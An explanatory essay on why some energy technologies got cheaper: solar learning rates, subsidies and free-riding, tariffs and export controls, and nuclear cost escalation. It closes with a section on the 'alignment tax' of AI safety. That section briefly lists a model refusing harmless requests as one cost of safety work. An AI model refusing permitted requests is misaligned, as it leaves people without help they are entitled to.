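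One successful technology can't prove that this order is always best, but the other evidence fits reasonably well. Research was the largest source of savings on solar modules before 2001, and larger factories mattered most afterwards. Research also greatly improved laptop batteries before carmakers needed huge numbers of them. But governments should keep funding research once the market is growing quickly, because manufacturers under pressure to fill orders have little reason to work on designs that might pay off in 20 years, and today's panels use ideas from laboratories of the 1980s.

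No fixed ratio of research to deployment would suit every technology. Nuñez-Jimenez, Knoeri and colleagues simulated 45 variations of Germany's solar policies in *Beyond Innovation and Deployment* and found that small changes in design could sometimes lead to very different outcomes. This result comes from a model, but it fits Germany's experience, where slightly slow tariff cuts led to enormous booms.

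Buying a technology in large quantities before it works well wastes money. In the mid-1970s, solar panels for use on the ground wore out within two years. A government that had bought millions would soon have needed to replace them, and buying a few hundred would have revealed the same faults.

Waiting also makes sense if costs are falling mainly because of progress in other industries, such as cheaper computer chips or better materials, since a rush of orders cannot speed up that progress much. The same is true if most of the cost is raw materials that factories cannot use more efficiently, because extra demand may make those materials more expensive.

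Governments can subsidise even a good product too much too quickly, as Germany did with solar panels during the silicon shortage. High prices encouraged companies to build more silicon plants, but once construction had begun, subsidising more panels could do little to speed it up.

A market can also be too small to lower costs, like the one Germany's "1,000 roofs" programme created. For a product that already works, the aim is to create a market large enough to justify the next factory, and to announce the support early enough for companies to build it. Governments can then increase their support if manufacturing costs fall, and spend more on research if they don't.

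## Who paid for cheap solar, and why did anyone go first?

Electricity customers in Europe and Japan paid for much of the early demand for solar panels. American taxpayers contributed through tax credits, and Chinese cities and state-owned banks provided cheap land and credit. Investors also lost a lot of money on manufacturers that went bankrupt. But anyone who buys a panel at today's export prices benefits from this spending, even in a country that never subsidised solar power.

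### Cheap panels as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who didn't pay. Street lighting is a common example. Knowing how to make solar panels cheaply is much closer to a public good than a panel itself, which can only be on one roof at a time. Manufacturers sell all over the world and copy each other's methods, so when one country pays to bring the price down, the others soon benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride, or wait for someone else to pay.

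Suppose it costs $30 billion to buy down the price of panels, as in the earlier example with a 20% learning rate, and that cheaper panels are then worth $300 billion to the world. A country that expects 5% of the benefit would receive $15 billion. Paying the whole bill would leave it $15 billion worse off, so it declines. If no country expects more than 5%, nobody pays, and the world misses a net gain of $270 billion.

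A group of countries with just over 10% of the benefit would gain slightly more than $30 billion, enough to cover the programme's full $30 billion cost even if no other country contributed. For example, three countries with 4% each would each gain $12 billion and pay $10 billion. None of them has a reason to leave, because the other two would gain only $24 billion between them and would give up the programme rather than pay $30 billion for it.

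Five such countries would pay only $6 billion each. But one of them could leave, pay nothing and still gain $12 billion, because the other four would together gain $48 billion, more than the $30 billion cost, and so would carry on. A larger group lowers the cost to each member but makes it harder to keep them all in.

The example leaves out what a country gets from its own panels, such as electricity, cleaner air and jobs. It also assumes that governments know the costs and benefits in advance.

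### How much of the benefit left Germany?

*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) estimates how much subsidies for buyers increased solar sales, and where. The study covers 2010 to 2015 and divides the world into four markets: Germany, Japan, the United States and everywhere else. It follows 15 manufacturers that together made about 70% of conventional silicon panels.

Gerarden first used quarterly sales, prices and subsidies to estimate how buyers respond to prices. A 1% price increase reduced sales by about 2.5% in Germany and by 1.3 to 1.5% in the other markets. Manufacturers don't publish what each panel costs them, so he worked it out from their market shares:

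cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ price sensitivity)

Price sensitivity here is the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. A company with 10% of the American market, where price sensitivity was 1.48, would have costs of about 93% of the price. The formula assumes that companies choose how much to sell to maximise profit, so a larger market share is a sign of lower costs.

Companies with more efficient panels tended to have lower costs. Rising efficiency explains between 3% and 32% of the fall in costs over the period, depending on what else Gerarden controlled for. Kavlak and colleagues' estimate of 12% for 2001 to 2012 is within that range.

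In the model, a manufacturer decides each quarter whether to pay about $109 million for an efficiency upgrade. Subsidies make upgrades more worthwhile by increasing sales. Saving one cent a watt is worth $10 million a year to a company that sells 1 GW of panels, and $30 million to one that sells 3 GW.

Gerarden then ran the model without subsidies. If costs had still fallen as they did, people would have installed 51% less solar capacity. If weaker sales had also slowed innovation, they would have installed 78% less, and prices would have fallen about a third as much.

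The 51% is the more reliable figure. For these simulations Gerarden used his lowest estimate of the effect of efficiency, which accounts for only about 3% of the fall in costs. To get to 78%, he assumed that subsidies sped up every other kind of cost reduction by the same proportion, which he calls "somewhat speculative". Larger factories were a major source of savings and depend heavily on expected sales, so the assumption could even be too cautious. But the model doesn't test it. The same assumption makes a large difference to the estimated benefits of the subsidies:

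| What subsidies are assumed to do | Benefits, including climate | Benefits, including climate and local air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Increase sales only | $40 billion | $75 billion |
| Also speed up efficiency gains | $41 billion | $77 billion |
| Also speed up all other cost reductions | $96 billion | $162 billion |

These are present values in 2010 dollars for 2010 to 2029. They include gains to buyers and manufacturers but don't subtract the cost of the subsidies.

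Other assumptions matter too. Buyers in the model never wait for prices to fall, which probably makes them look less sensitive to price than they are. The model also assumes that no manufacturers enter or leave the industry, and that subsidies don't affect the price of silicon, although solar manufacturers had become its main buyers. The efficiency estimate assumes that the companies with better panels had no other, unmeasured cost advantage.

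To see who benefited from German policy, Gerarden simulated the market without Germany's subsidies, leaving other countries' in place. With fewer German customers, manufacturers innovate less, panels stay more expensive and people everywhere buy fewer of them. The innovation induced by Germany's subsidies led to extra installations, 86% of them outside Germany. *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector*, a 2025 review by Gerarden, Reguant and Xu, puts the share at 88%, citing the 2023 journal version of *Demanding Innovation*. Neither figure includes the panels that Germans bought because of the tariff itself.

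A figure of this size isn't surprising. Germany bought about 13% of the panels sold in the four markets, so if lower prices had raised sales by the same percentage everywhere, about 87% of the increase would have been abroad. As long as panels can cross borders freely, any country with a small share of the world market will pay for price declines that mostly benefit buyers elsewhere.

### Inventions and learning abroad

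Subsidies can also lead to inventions in other countries. *The impact of technology-push and demand-pull policies on technical change* (Peters, Schneider and colleagues, 2012) studied solar patents in 15 wealthy countries from 1978 to 2005. It found that growing markets at home and abroad both led to more patents, with no sign that domestic growth had a stronger effect. It also found no evidence that one country's public research funding led to more patents elsewhere. A government that wants inventions at home may therefore prefer to fund research and leave it to other countries to subsidise buyers.

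In wind power, by contrast, additional demand at home increased invention 12 times as much as additional demand abroad, according to Dechezleprêtre and Glachant (2014) in *Does foreign environmental policy influence domestic innovation?* They examined wind patents in 28 countries from 1991 to 2008, measuring demand by how much wind power each country generated. They attribute the gap partly to trade barriers and weak patent protection, which make foreign markets less valuable to inventors.

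Foreign demand could still have a larger total effect. For a country with 5% of the world market, foreign demand is 19 times as large as domestic demand, which more than makes up for an effect per unit that is one-twelfth as strong.

The value of a subsidy depends on whether these later benefits count. Gerarden and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hahn and three co-authors that compared American climate policies by their benefits per dollar of net cost to the government. Renewable energy subsidies had by far the highest return of any climate subsidy in the study, and learning-by-doing contributed substantially to that result for both solar and wind.

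Studies of individual programmes are less consistent. One found that California's rebates for rooftop solar cost more than they were worth, even after counting what installers learned. Preliminary results from another suggest that the benefits to the state exceeded the costs. A study of Japanese panel makers from 1997 to 2007 found that they learned too little to justify the country's subsidies without counting the environmental benefits.

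A calculation that includes all the learning benefits can show that a subsidy was good for the world without showing that the country paying for it gained.

### Why some governments paid anyway

Opposition to nuclear power was one reason Germany subsidized solar early. The Green party grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, and the Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In 2000, the year of the new solar tariff, their coalition government agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. People who wanted an alternative to it had a reason to support solar whether or not other countries adopted it.

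Japan had long subsidised solar roofs, but it bought few panels in 2010 and 2011. Its market grew rapidly once the government introduced a generous feed-in tariff after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Over the six years in Gerarden's study, Japan bought 22 GW of panels, compared with Germany's 15 GW.

Governments also hoped to build an industry. Dechezleprêtre and Glachant point out that political leaders often argue that ambitious environmental policies will give local companies a technological lead and create jobs. This was a reasonable hope for solar in 2000, when most panels came from Japan, Europe and the United States. German politicians could expect much of the money to go to German factories, even though the tariff paid for electricity from any panel, wherever it was made. The factories later became a political reason to keep the tariff high.

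The German government also expected to pay far less than it did. The environment ministry's forecast in 2000 was a small fraction of the later surcharge. Parliament raised and then removed the original limit on solar capacity in separate decisions, so it did not have to approve the total cost at the start.

Hoppmann compares this history to what the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called "compulsive sequences" in technology, in which solving one problem exposes the next. We can't know whether parliament would have passed the law if it had known the eventual cost, but the law would have been harder to pass.

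German politicians did consider the price of panels, and they scheduled tariff cuts because they expected costs to fall. But they had enough reasons of their own to act without calculating what cheap panels would be worth to everyone else.

### Tariffs after the factories moved

As production moved to China, manufacturers in the United States and Europe asked for protection. In 2012 the American government imposed anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on imports it considers unfairly cheap. The rates were 18 to 32% for the large Chinese manufacturers that cooperated with the investigation and about 250% for the rest. The government added separate duties to offset Chinese subsidies. In 2014 it extended the tariffs to close loopholes, such as the one for panels assembled in China from Taiwanese cells.

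The European Union set anti-dumping duties of 27 to 65% on Chinese solar panels. Under an agreement with China, manufacturers could avoid the duties by selling above a minimum price and within an annual quota. European imports of the panels fell sharply, but the decline had begun before the duties, when governments were cutting feed-in tariffs.

European and American policy then diverged. The EU ended its duties and minimum price in 2018, after the insolvency of SolarWorld, which Gerarden and colleagues describe as the EU's last major manufacturer. The EU had little solar manufacturing left to protect, and imports from China grew again. In the same year, the United States added a 30% tariff on cells and panels from nearly every major exporter to its existing duties. It also put a tariff of up to 25% on many Chinese goods. The Biden administration extended the tariff on cells and panels until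 2026 and raised the one on Chinese goods to 50%.

Chinese companies responded to the tariffs by building factories in Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, which became the main sources of American imports. Houde and Wang, whose study Gerarden and colleagues review, found that each dollar of tariff raised the price of home solar systems by more than a dollar, and that manufacturers' gains were negligible compared with buyers' losses. Counting the environmental harm from fewer installations made the total loss about ten times as large.

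Another study found that American manufacturers did gain sales, but that the wider benefits to local industry were too small to justify the tariffs. Neither study puts a value on national security, which is now the official reason for protection. According to the White House, the American share of world polysilicon capacity fell from 50% in 2005 to less than 2% in 2024, as reported in Global Times' *Trump signs executive order to impose 15 pct tariff on polysilicon products* (2026). Gerarden and colleagues are sceptical of the security argument because installed panels keep working if imports stop, whereas a country that loses its oil supply soon runs out of fuel.

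The newest American measures took effect on 4 December 2026. Shanghai Metals Market's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026) lists minimum import prices of 38 cents a watt for modules and 22 cents for cells, plus a 15% tariff for most countries. An importer who pays 25 cents a watt for a module owes the 15% tariff and, if the paperwork is in order, another 13 cents a watt to reach the minimum.

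Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026) reports that most new American orders already cost 40 cents per watt or more. The Chinese export price in July was 10.9 cents. The United States is therefore denying its own buyers much of the worldwide price decline it helped pay for.

### China's proposed export controls

China may now restrict the other part of the public good, the knowledge of how to make panels cheaply. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 12 of them for solar manufacturing, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

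AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026) reports that China's proposed rules would ban exports of technology for making some very thin wafers, purifying silicon more cheaply, and making cells with perovskite, a newer material that can raise efficiency. Technology for advanced silicon cells such as TOPCon would be restricted but not banned. The government cites the growing use of solar technology in aerospace and defence. Analysts say China also wants to preserve its lead as India tries to build its own solar industry.

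*Beyond Solar Panels* (2026) explains that the proposed rules would not cover finished panels. Buyers abroad could still import cheap panels, but companies would find it harder to build competing factories with Chinese equipment. Chinese solar companies themselves started out with foreign equipment, using complete production lines from Germany.

The United States is especially exposed to China's proposed export controls. It can assemble about 75 GW of modules a year but make only 10.6 GW of cells, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *US Extends Tariff Exclusions, China Eyes Export Curbs*. In November the American government extended tariff exemptions for 14 types of Chinese solar equipment because the country needs the equipment to build more cell factories. Several of these types are in categories that China has proposed to control, although the rules would cover only the more advanced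 versions.

### Would anyone go first again?

A medium-sized country is unlikely to repeat what Germany did on the same terms. Governments have seen how much Germany and Spain spent and how the factories later moved abroad. Many now limit total spending or award support through auctions. American law now subsidises domestic manufacturing as well as buyers, the EU aims to make at least 40% of the clean technology it needs by 2030, and India combines import tariffs with production subsidies.

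A country has more reason to go first if it keeps more of the benefit, but other countries may then get less. China, for example, kept nearly all of the gain from its electric car subsidies, but its approved-supplier list for batteries left the world as a whole worse off.

Some countries are large enough that going first is in their own interest. In the earlier example, a country that received half the benefit would gain $150 billion from a $30 billion programme, so it would be worth paying for alone. The free-rider problem is worst when a market consists of many small buyers, but solar demand is now much more concentrated. In 2023 China installed roughly as much solar capacity as the rest of the world combined.

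Shipping costs also affect whether a country keeps the industry it subsidizes. Wind turbines are expensive to ship, and European manufacturers still supply most of those installed in Europe. A 2003 study cited by Gerarden and colleagues concluded that Denmark's wind industry had been worth the subsidies that helped create it. Solar panels are cheap to ship, which spread the price decline around the world but made it harder for Germany to keep its factories.

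Peters and colleagues suggest that countries could share the cost through joint programmes. A few large buyers could then fund a technology that none of them would pay for alone. The countries would probably also have to agree on who gets the factories, which the United States and China have been fighting over since 2012.

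## Which technologies stayed expensive despite long support?

Researchers often study solar panels and batteries because they became cheap. Suppose governments back ten technologies, and two have a learning rate of 20% while the other eight never get cheaper. The average learning rate is 4%, but anyone who studies only the two successes will expect 20% from the next technology. Statistical studies have a similar problem, because products that never sell leave few prices to analyse. Farmer and Lafond also left nuclear electricity and other technologies that weren't improving out of their forecasting tests.

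Nuclear power is the best-documented example of a technology that stayed expensive even though the world built a lot of it. A technology can also stay expensive because the world never builds much of it.

### Why American reactors became more expensive

Researchers usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if builders finished it overnight and so paid no interest. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined the overnight costs of 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that the cost of a new plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled.

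An average across many designs could hide savings within each one, so Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 GW of capacity. Costs rose for all four, although one international set of guidelines assumes that they fall by 6% per doubling once a design has passed 8 GW. For three of the designs, the first plant was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest.

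The researchers split the cost of a common Westinghouse plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase. A 1988 government database lists new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, rework by crews, repeated design changes and low morale as causes.

Work on site also slowed. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by 50%. Interviews with workers suggest they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, work areas were overcrowded, or crews got in each other's way. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) reports that builders of recent Western plants started work with much of the design unfinished.

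The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took 11 years and cost $35 billion, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*. The initial estimate was $14 billion. At Vogtle and another site that its owners abandoned in 2017, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

It is harder to say how much of the increase came from safety requirements. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspections and other safety measures that interrupted work on site. They also found that most of the increase came after 1987, when a new design made the steel shell five times as thick. They classify this change as research, not safety, although the design was partly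 meant to cool the reactor safely without action by operators. Safety could therefore account for well over 30% of the building's cost increase. The building was only 3 to 4% of the cost of the plants from 1976 and 1987, so safety's share may be different for the rest of the plant.

Rules that changed during construction were especially expensive. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that reactors unfinished at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. But the industry was already in trouble. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) note in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

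### Did reactor costs have to rise?

France avoided many of the American problems, but its costs still rose. A single state utility, EDF, ordered 58 reactors in large batches of standard designs, and safety regulation was stable. *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimates that the last four reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after inflation. Grubler could not get the cost of each reactor, so he divided EDF's yearly construction spending among the reactors it was building at the time. Average construction time doubled from 63 to 126 months.

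Grubler mainly blames EDF's move to larger reactors and the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one. He thinks safety improvements had little effect. In the 2010 journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, he calls the programme a case of "negative learning by doing".

In 2012 France's national audit office published construction costs for the country's whole nuclear fleet. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) found in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* that these costs rose by 3.76% a year, compared with 8.97% in Grubler's estimates. The 8.97% figure looks too high, since a 3.5-fold rise over about 20 years is closer to 6% a year. In the audit data, the most expensive pair of reactors cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

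Part of the remaining gap probably comes from interest, which Grubler's spending data include. Koomey and colleagues, including Grubler, also object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. Even on the lower figures, the most standardised programme in the West didn't make reactors cheaper.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that EDF built later reactors of the same type more cheaply, but each new type cost more. They had data on only 29 pairs of reactors, and reactor size, experience and construction time all rose together, so the evidence for learning is fairly weak. They also found that reactors with better safety records had cost more, which suggests Grubler was too quick to dismiss safety as a reason for rising costs.

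Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, disputed the idea that costs inevitably rise. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose less in most countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. A summary by the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes that South Korea began by importing large, proven reactors and that a single utility designs, builds and runs all the country's reactors.

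Koomey and colleagues reply that South Korea is the only one of the seven where costs appear to have fallen in the modern era, and that its figures come from the utility and were not independently audited. They also object to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest and therefore understate the cost of delays. If a builder spends the money evenly and borrows at 7%, interest adds about 20% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and more than 40% to one that takes ten.

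Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, accuse their critics of confusing rising costs with budget overruns. The distinction matters because a reactor can go over budget and still cost less than the last one. But it doesn't answer the objection about the Korean data.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that Chinese nuclear construction costs halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level, whereas American costs had risen about tenfold since the 1960s. They credit stable rules, cheap state finance and, above all, domestic suppliers, some of whose components cost half as much as imported ones. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor within six years, while French and American ones need roughly twice as long.

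Independent audits are rare for Chinese reactors too, but the difference from the United States is too large to dismiss. Nuclear power evidently doesn't have to become more expensive. But a country can make the saving from replacing imports only once. China's fleet has since grown from around ten reactors to 58, or about two and a half doublings. With a 20% learning rate, costs would have fallen by more than 40%, but they barely changed.

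### Other slow or stalled technologies

Nuclear power is unusual among the technologies that stayed expensive because its costs rose so much. The others have become cheaper but not cheap enough, or have had little chance to improve.

| Technology | Amount built | Cost | Enough to test learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | About 600 reactors | Rose in most countries, level in China | Yes |
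| Hydropower | 1,296 GW | Electricity up 41% since 2010 | Yes, but the sites also change |
| Offshore wind | Over 80 GW | Down 63% since 2010, but rising in Europe | Yes |
| Concentrating solar power | 8.4 GW | Down 72% since 2010, up 9% in 2025 | Barely |
| Electrolysers | About 2 GW by the end of 2024 | Rose outside China after 2021 | No |
| Household fuel cells | Several hundred thousand, mostly in Japan | Down by about two-thirds | Partly |
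| Carbon capture | About 50 million tonnes a year | No clear trend | No, for power plants |

Electricity from new offshore wind farms cost $208 per MWh in 2010 and $78 in 2025, according to Dardour and colleagues. The global average has changed little since 2020 because costs fell in China and rose in Europe and North America. In 2025 the average for new projects rose 24% in Europe, to $99, and fell 13% in China, to $49. European developers paid more for turbines, grid connections and loans. In 2023 a British auction attracted no offshore wind bids because the government had set the maximum price too low. European companies kept building wind farms and costs did not fall, but much of the increase came from higher interest rates and material prices, so the increase doesn't show that companies had stopped learning how to build more efficiently.

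**Concentrating solar power** plants use mirrors to heat a fluid, often molten salt, which can drive a turbine after sunset. The cost of their electricity fell from $412 per MWh in 2010 to $106 in 2024, then rose to $115 in 2025, even though the plants became 36% cheaper to build that year. Dardour and colleagues attribute the rise to new Chinese plants that run for fewer hours. Developers now build these plants with smaller mirror fields, to fill in when nearby wind and solar farms produce too little.

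The concentrating solar power industry has had little opportunity to learn from experience because it has built so little. Its total capacity worldwide is only slightly more than the 7.4 GW of ordinary panels that Germany installed in 2010. Operators do seem to improve with practice. One Chinese plant produced 10% of its theoretical maximum in its first full year and 28% in 2025. But panels with batteries can now supply steady power in sunny places for $54 to $82 per MWh, so concentrating solar power must be cheaper to compete than it had to be in 2010.

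Electrolysers make hydrogen from water, and fuel cells do the reverse, combining hydrogen with oxygen to produce electricity. Companies have used electrolysers since the 1920s, but few bought them because hydrogen from natural gas was nearly always cheaper. Installed electrolysers outside China cost around $2,000 per kilowatt in 2023, up from 2021, while Chinese systems cost much less. So few are in use that a handful of projects can change the average.

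Like solar panels, fuel cells powered spacecraft in the 1960s. Japan began subsidising household fuel cells in 2009, and their price fell from about 3 million yen to 1 million over the next decade, but they remained an expensive way to heat and power a home. Sales of fuel-cell cars peaked at only about 20,000 a year, while battery-powered cars improved quickly and could use the existing electricity grid.

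**Carbon capture.** A capture plant separates carbon dioxide from exhaust gas so that operators can store it underground. Most capacity is at gas-processing and other industrial plants, where separation is relatively easy. Power companies have built very few large projects. The Kemper plant in Mississippi was supposed to turn coal into gas and capture the carbon, but its cost rose from about $3 billion to $7.5 billion, and its owner gave up on coal in 2017. A few custom-built plants are not enough to establish a learning rate. Capture also always adds to a plant's running costs, so it needs a carbon price, a subsidy or a legal requirement even if the equipment gets cheap.

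**Hydropower.** Engineers have built dams for more than a century, but electricity from new ones cost $62 per MWh in 2025, up from $44 in 2010. Dams, tunnels and other civil works typically make up 50 to 70% of the construction cost and depend on local geography. If developers use the best sites first, costs can rise even when builders become more skilled.

### Four explanations

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) classifies technologies by how complex their design is and how much each unit must be adapted to its location or user. Solar modules are simple and standardised, nuclear and carbon capture plants are complex and customised, and wind turbines fall in between. A module factory can test a small change on thousands of identical products, whereas a reactor builder works on a different site each time, often with a new workforce.

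This fits most of the cases above, and it helps explain why even standard American reactor designs didn't get cheaper. The reactor was standard, but much of the plant around it and the work on site were not. The classification may also explain why reactors don't improve as fast as solar panels, but it can't explain why Chinese and American reactor costs moved in opposite directions, since Chinese reactors are about as complex as Western ones.

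*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson et al., 2020) compared technologies by the size and cost of a single unit. Those with smaller, cheaper units tended to spread faster and have higher learning rates. Companies can make many copies of a small unit, try new versions often, and lose less money when one fails. Koomey and colleagues distinguish between the savings from making each unit larger, as reactor builders tried to do, and the savings from making more units in larger factories.

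Wind power fits this theory badly, because turbines became cheaper per unit of electricity while growing from a few dozen kilowatts to many megawatts. Fuel cells also fit badly, because they are small and suited to factory production but have stayed expensive. Small units make fast learning easier, but companies still need customers and a design with room to improve.

**Connected parts.** McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*, offer a mathematical reason why complex products learn slowly. In their model, changing one part of a product also changes the cost of the parts connected to it. Engineers try changes at random and keep one only if the whole group of affected parts becomes cheaper. Over many attempts, cost follows an experience curve with the exponent:

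b = 1/(*γ* × *d*)

Here *d* is the number of parts that change together, and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If *γ* is 1 and attempts increase in proportion to production, the learning rate is 50% when each part can change separately, 21% when three change together and 7% when ten do. Improvements are rarer when more parts change together because a change that helps one part is likely to make another worse.

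The model gives a plausible reason for slow learning, but it can't explain rising costs, because in the model engineers reject every change that makes the product more expensive. In American nuclear construction, regulators required some costly changes and designers made others. Grubler discusses an older theory in which costs can rise because experience leads companies to build larger and more complicated plants. That theory fits France but not South Korea, if the Korean figures are right.

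New safety requirements clearly raised the cost of American nuclear plants, especially those that were half-built. They explain less of the rise in costs in France, where rules were stable. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China adopted more advanced safety features sooner than planned, without a large increase in average costs. Builders seem to cope better with strict rules if they know them before they start.

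These explanations are also hard to separate, because the same technologies tend to be large, complex, customised and heavily regulated, as nuclear power is. A few dozen technologies are too few to establish which trait matters most, particularly when researchers choose the traits after seeing which technologies became cheap.

### Could anyone have picked the winners?

In the late 1960s, nuclear power would have met Lafond and colleagues' condition for support, a record of costs falling with experience. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied the same seven countries as Lovering and colleagues and found that costs fell rapidly until then and rose rapidly afterwards. Koomey and colleagues argue that the early plants were too small and too different from later ones to be much of a guide to them, but governments at the time had no later plants to compare them with.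 Some of the early plants were also "turnkey" plants, which manufacturers sold at a fixed price, so low prices didn't necessarily mean low costs.

Choosing technologies by their traits would have worked somewhat better. Someone in 1975 who favoured small, standardised products would have chosen solar panels and batteries and been wary of nuclear power. But they might also have chosen fuel cells and electrolysers, and they would have had no obvious reason to prefer silicon solar panels to thin film, which many companies expected to win.

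Fusion offers a fairer test because nobody has built a commercial plant yet. In *Nuclear energy*, Tang, Noll and colleagues used unit size, complexity and need for customisation to predict fusion's learning rate. They expect 2 to 8%, while earlier projections assumed 8 to 20%. According to Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion's future economics*, they scored fusion plants by interviewing experts from companies and public institutions. They advise governments not to fund the two leading approaches to fusion as a core part of future clean energy. That advice seems too strong because no one has tested the method on future technologies, but the forecast is a good reason not to plan on fusion becoming cheap quickly.

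If government support can only improve the odds that a technology gets cheaper, governments should try many technologies on a small scale and expand support for the ones that work. Suppose full support costs $30 billion per technology, and two of ten candidates will succeed. Fully funding all ten costs $150 billion per success. Spending the first $2 billion on a trial of each, then continuing with only the two that get cheaper, costs $38 billion per success. Trials can mislead, as early reactors did. If two of the failures also look promising and receive full support, the cost rises to $66 billion per success, still less than half the cost of fully funding all ten.

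Small units make trials cheap, which is useful even if they don't cause faster learning. At the 1980 cost of $29 a watt, going from 1 MW of solar panels to 8 MW would have cost at most about $200 million and shown how costs changed over three doublings of production. The same three doublings for nuclear power, from one reactor to eight, would cost more than $120 billion at Vogtle's price. Builders would also have to choose between waiting a decade for lessons from each reactor and starting several before they had learned much from the first.

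A portfolio of only small technologies whose costs fall quickly could still leave gaps. Solar panels produce little power in a northern winter, and batteries don't remove carbon dioxide from a cement factory's exhaust. A government may reasonably pay for a technology whose cost falls slowly if it does something the cheap ones can't, as long as the budget assumes it will stay expensive.

Ending support is harder, because by the time a technology fails, it has employees, suppliers and local politicians who want the funding to continue. But a trial saves money only if the government stops funding the failures. Governments can make this easier by setting cost targets and an end date before the first factory opens. They also need to allow for temporary setbacks, since a government that judged solar panels only by their prices during the silicon shortage could have ended support just before prices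 fell sharply.

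## What does making AI systems safe cost, and is the cost falling?

Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system safe the alignment tax. It includes money, delay and lost capability. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed ways to deal with it in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, divides his approaches into two. The first is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The second is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to make safe or by changing existing kinds so that they become easier.

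Solar power combined these two approaches. German electricity customers paid the extra cost of early panels, and their payments probably helped to lower it. For AI safety to work the same way, someone has to be able to tell how much extra a safety technique costs and whether that cost falls as developers use the technique more.

### What counts towards the tax

Safety work can require extra computing when a developer trains a model and whenever someone uses it. The model may become worse at other tasks or refuse harmless requests. Staff spend time on safety that they could have spent on new products, and their tests can delay a release.

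Developers pay some of these costs once per model and others every time the model is used. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and spends $4 billion of it running its models. A safeguard that adds 23.7% to running costs would cost about $950 million a year, and one that adds 1% would cost $40 million. If safety tests delay by a month a new model that would have raised revenue by 10%, the developer loses about $83 million in revenue. Developers have published the running costs of some safeguards but seldom say how much they spend on staff time or lose to delays, so the published figures may leave out most of the total cost.

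### Why a tax of zero matters

A developer that skips an expensive safeguard can charge less than its competitors or release its model sooner. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that if safety doesn't reduce performance, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. Developers may still accept a small disadvantage for the sake of safety, since some customers will pay for a more reliable product and companies worry about lawsuits. But even a small disadvantage may matter to a developer that is short of money or slightly behind its rivals.

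A tax of zero is roughly equivalent to price parity for solar power. Solar panels could become even cheaper than coal plants because they replaced those plants. But a filter added to a finished AI model is more like carbon capture, which always adds to a power plant's running costs. Engineers can bring the cost of a filter close to zero but not below it. The tax can be negative only if a safety method also makes the product better.

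In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an early test of how steering language models toward safer behavior affects their abilities. They gave the models a 4,600-word introduction of 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On two programming tests, the introduction made the smaller models significantly worse but the two largest noticeably better. On a language test called Lambada, it slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changes in formatting affected the scores far more.

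The introduction also used computing power every time the model ran. Askell and colleagues trained models to behave as if they had already read it, which moved that computing from everyday use to training. People who compared the two versions preferred the one with the full introduction about 53% of the time, so some quality may have been lost. The researchers warned that stronger safety methods could still be costly.

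Commercial incentives will lead developers to adopt methods with a negative tax, because customers notice when an assistant is rude or useless. Developers have less commercial reason to adopt methods that prevent rare disasters or harm to people who aren't customers.

### Capability lost in training

The best-known early losses in performance came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way in 2022, they became worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training text.

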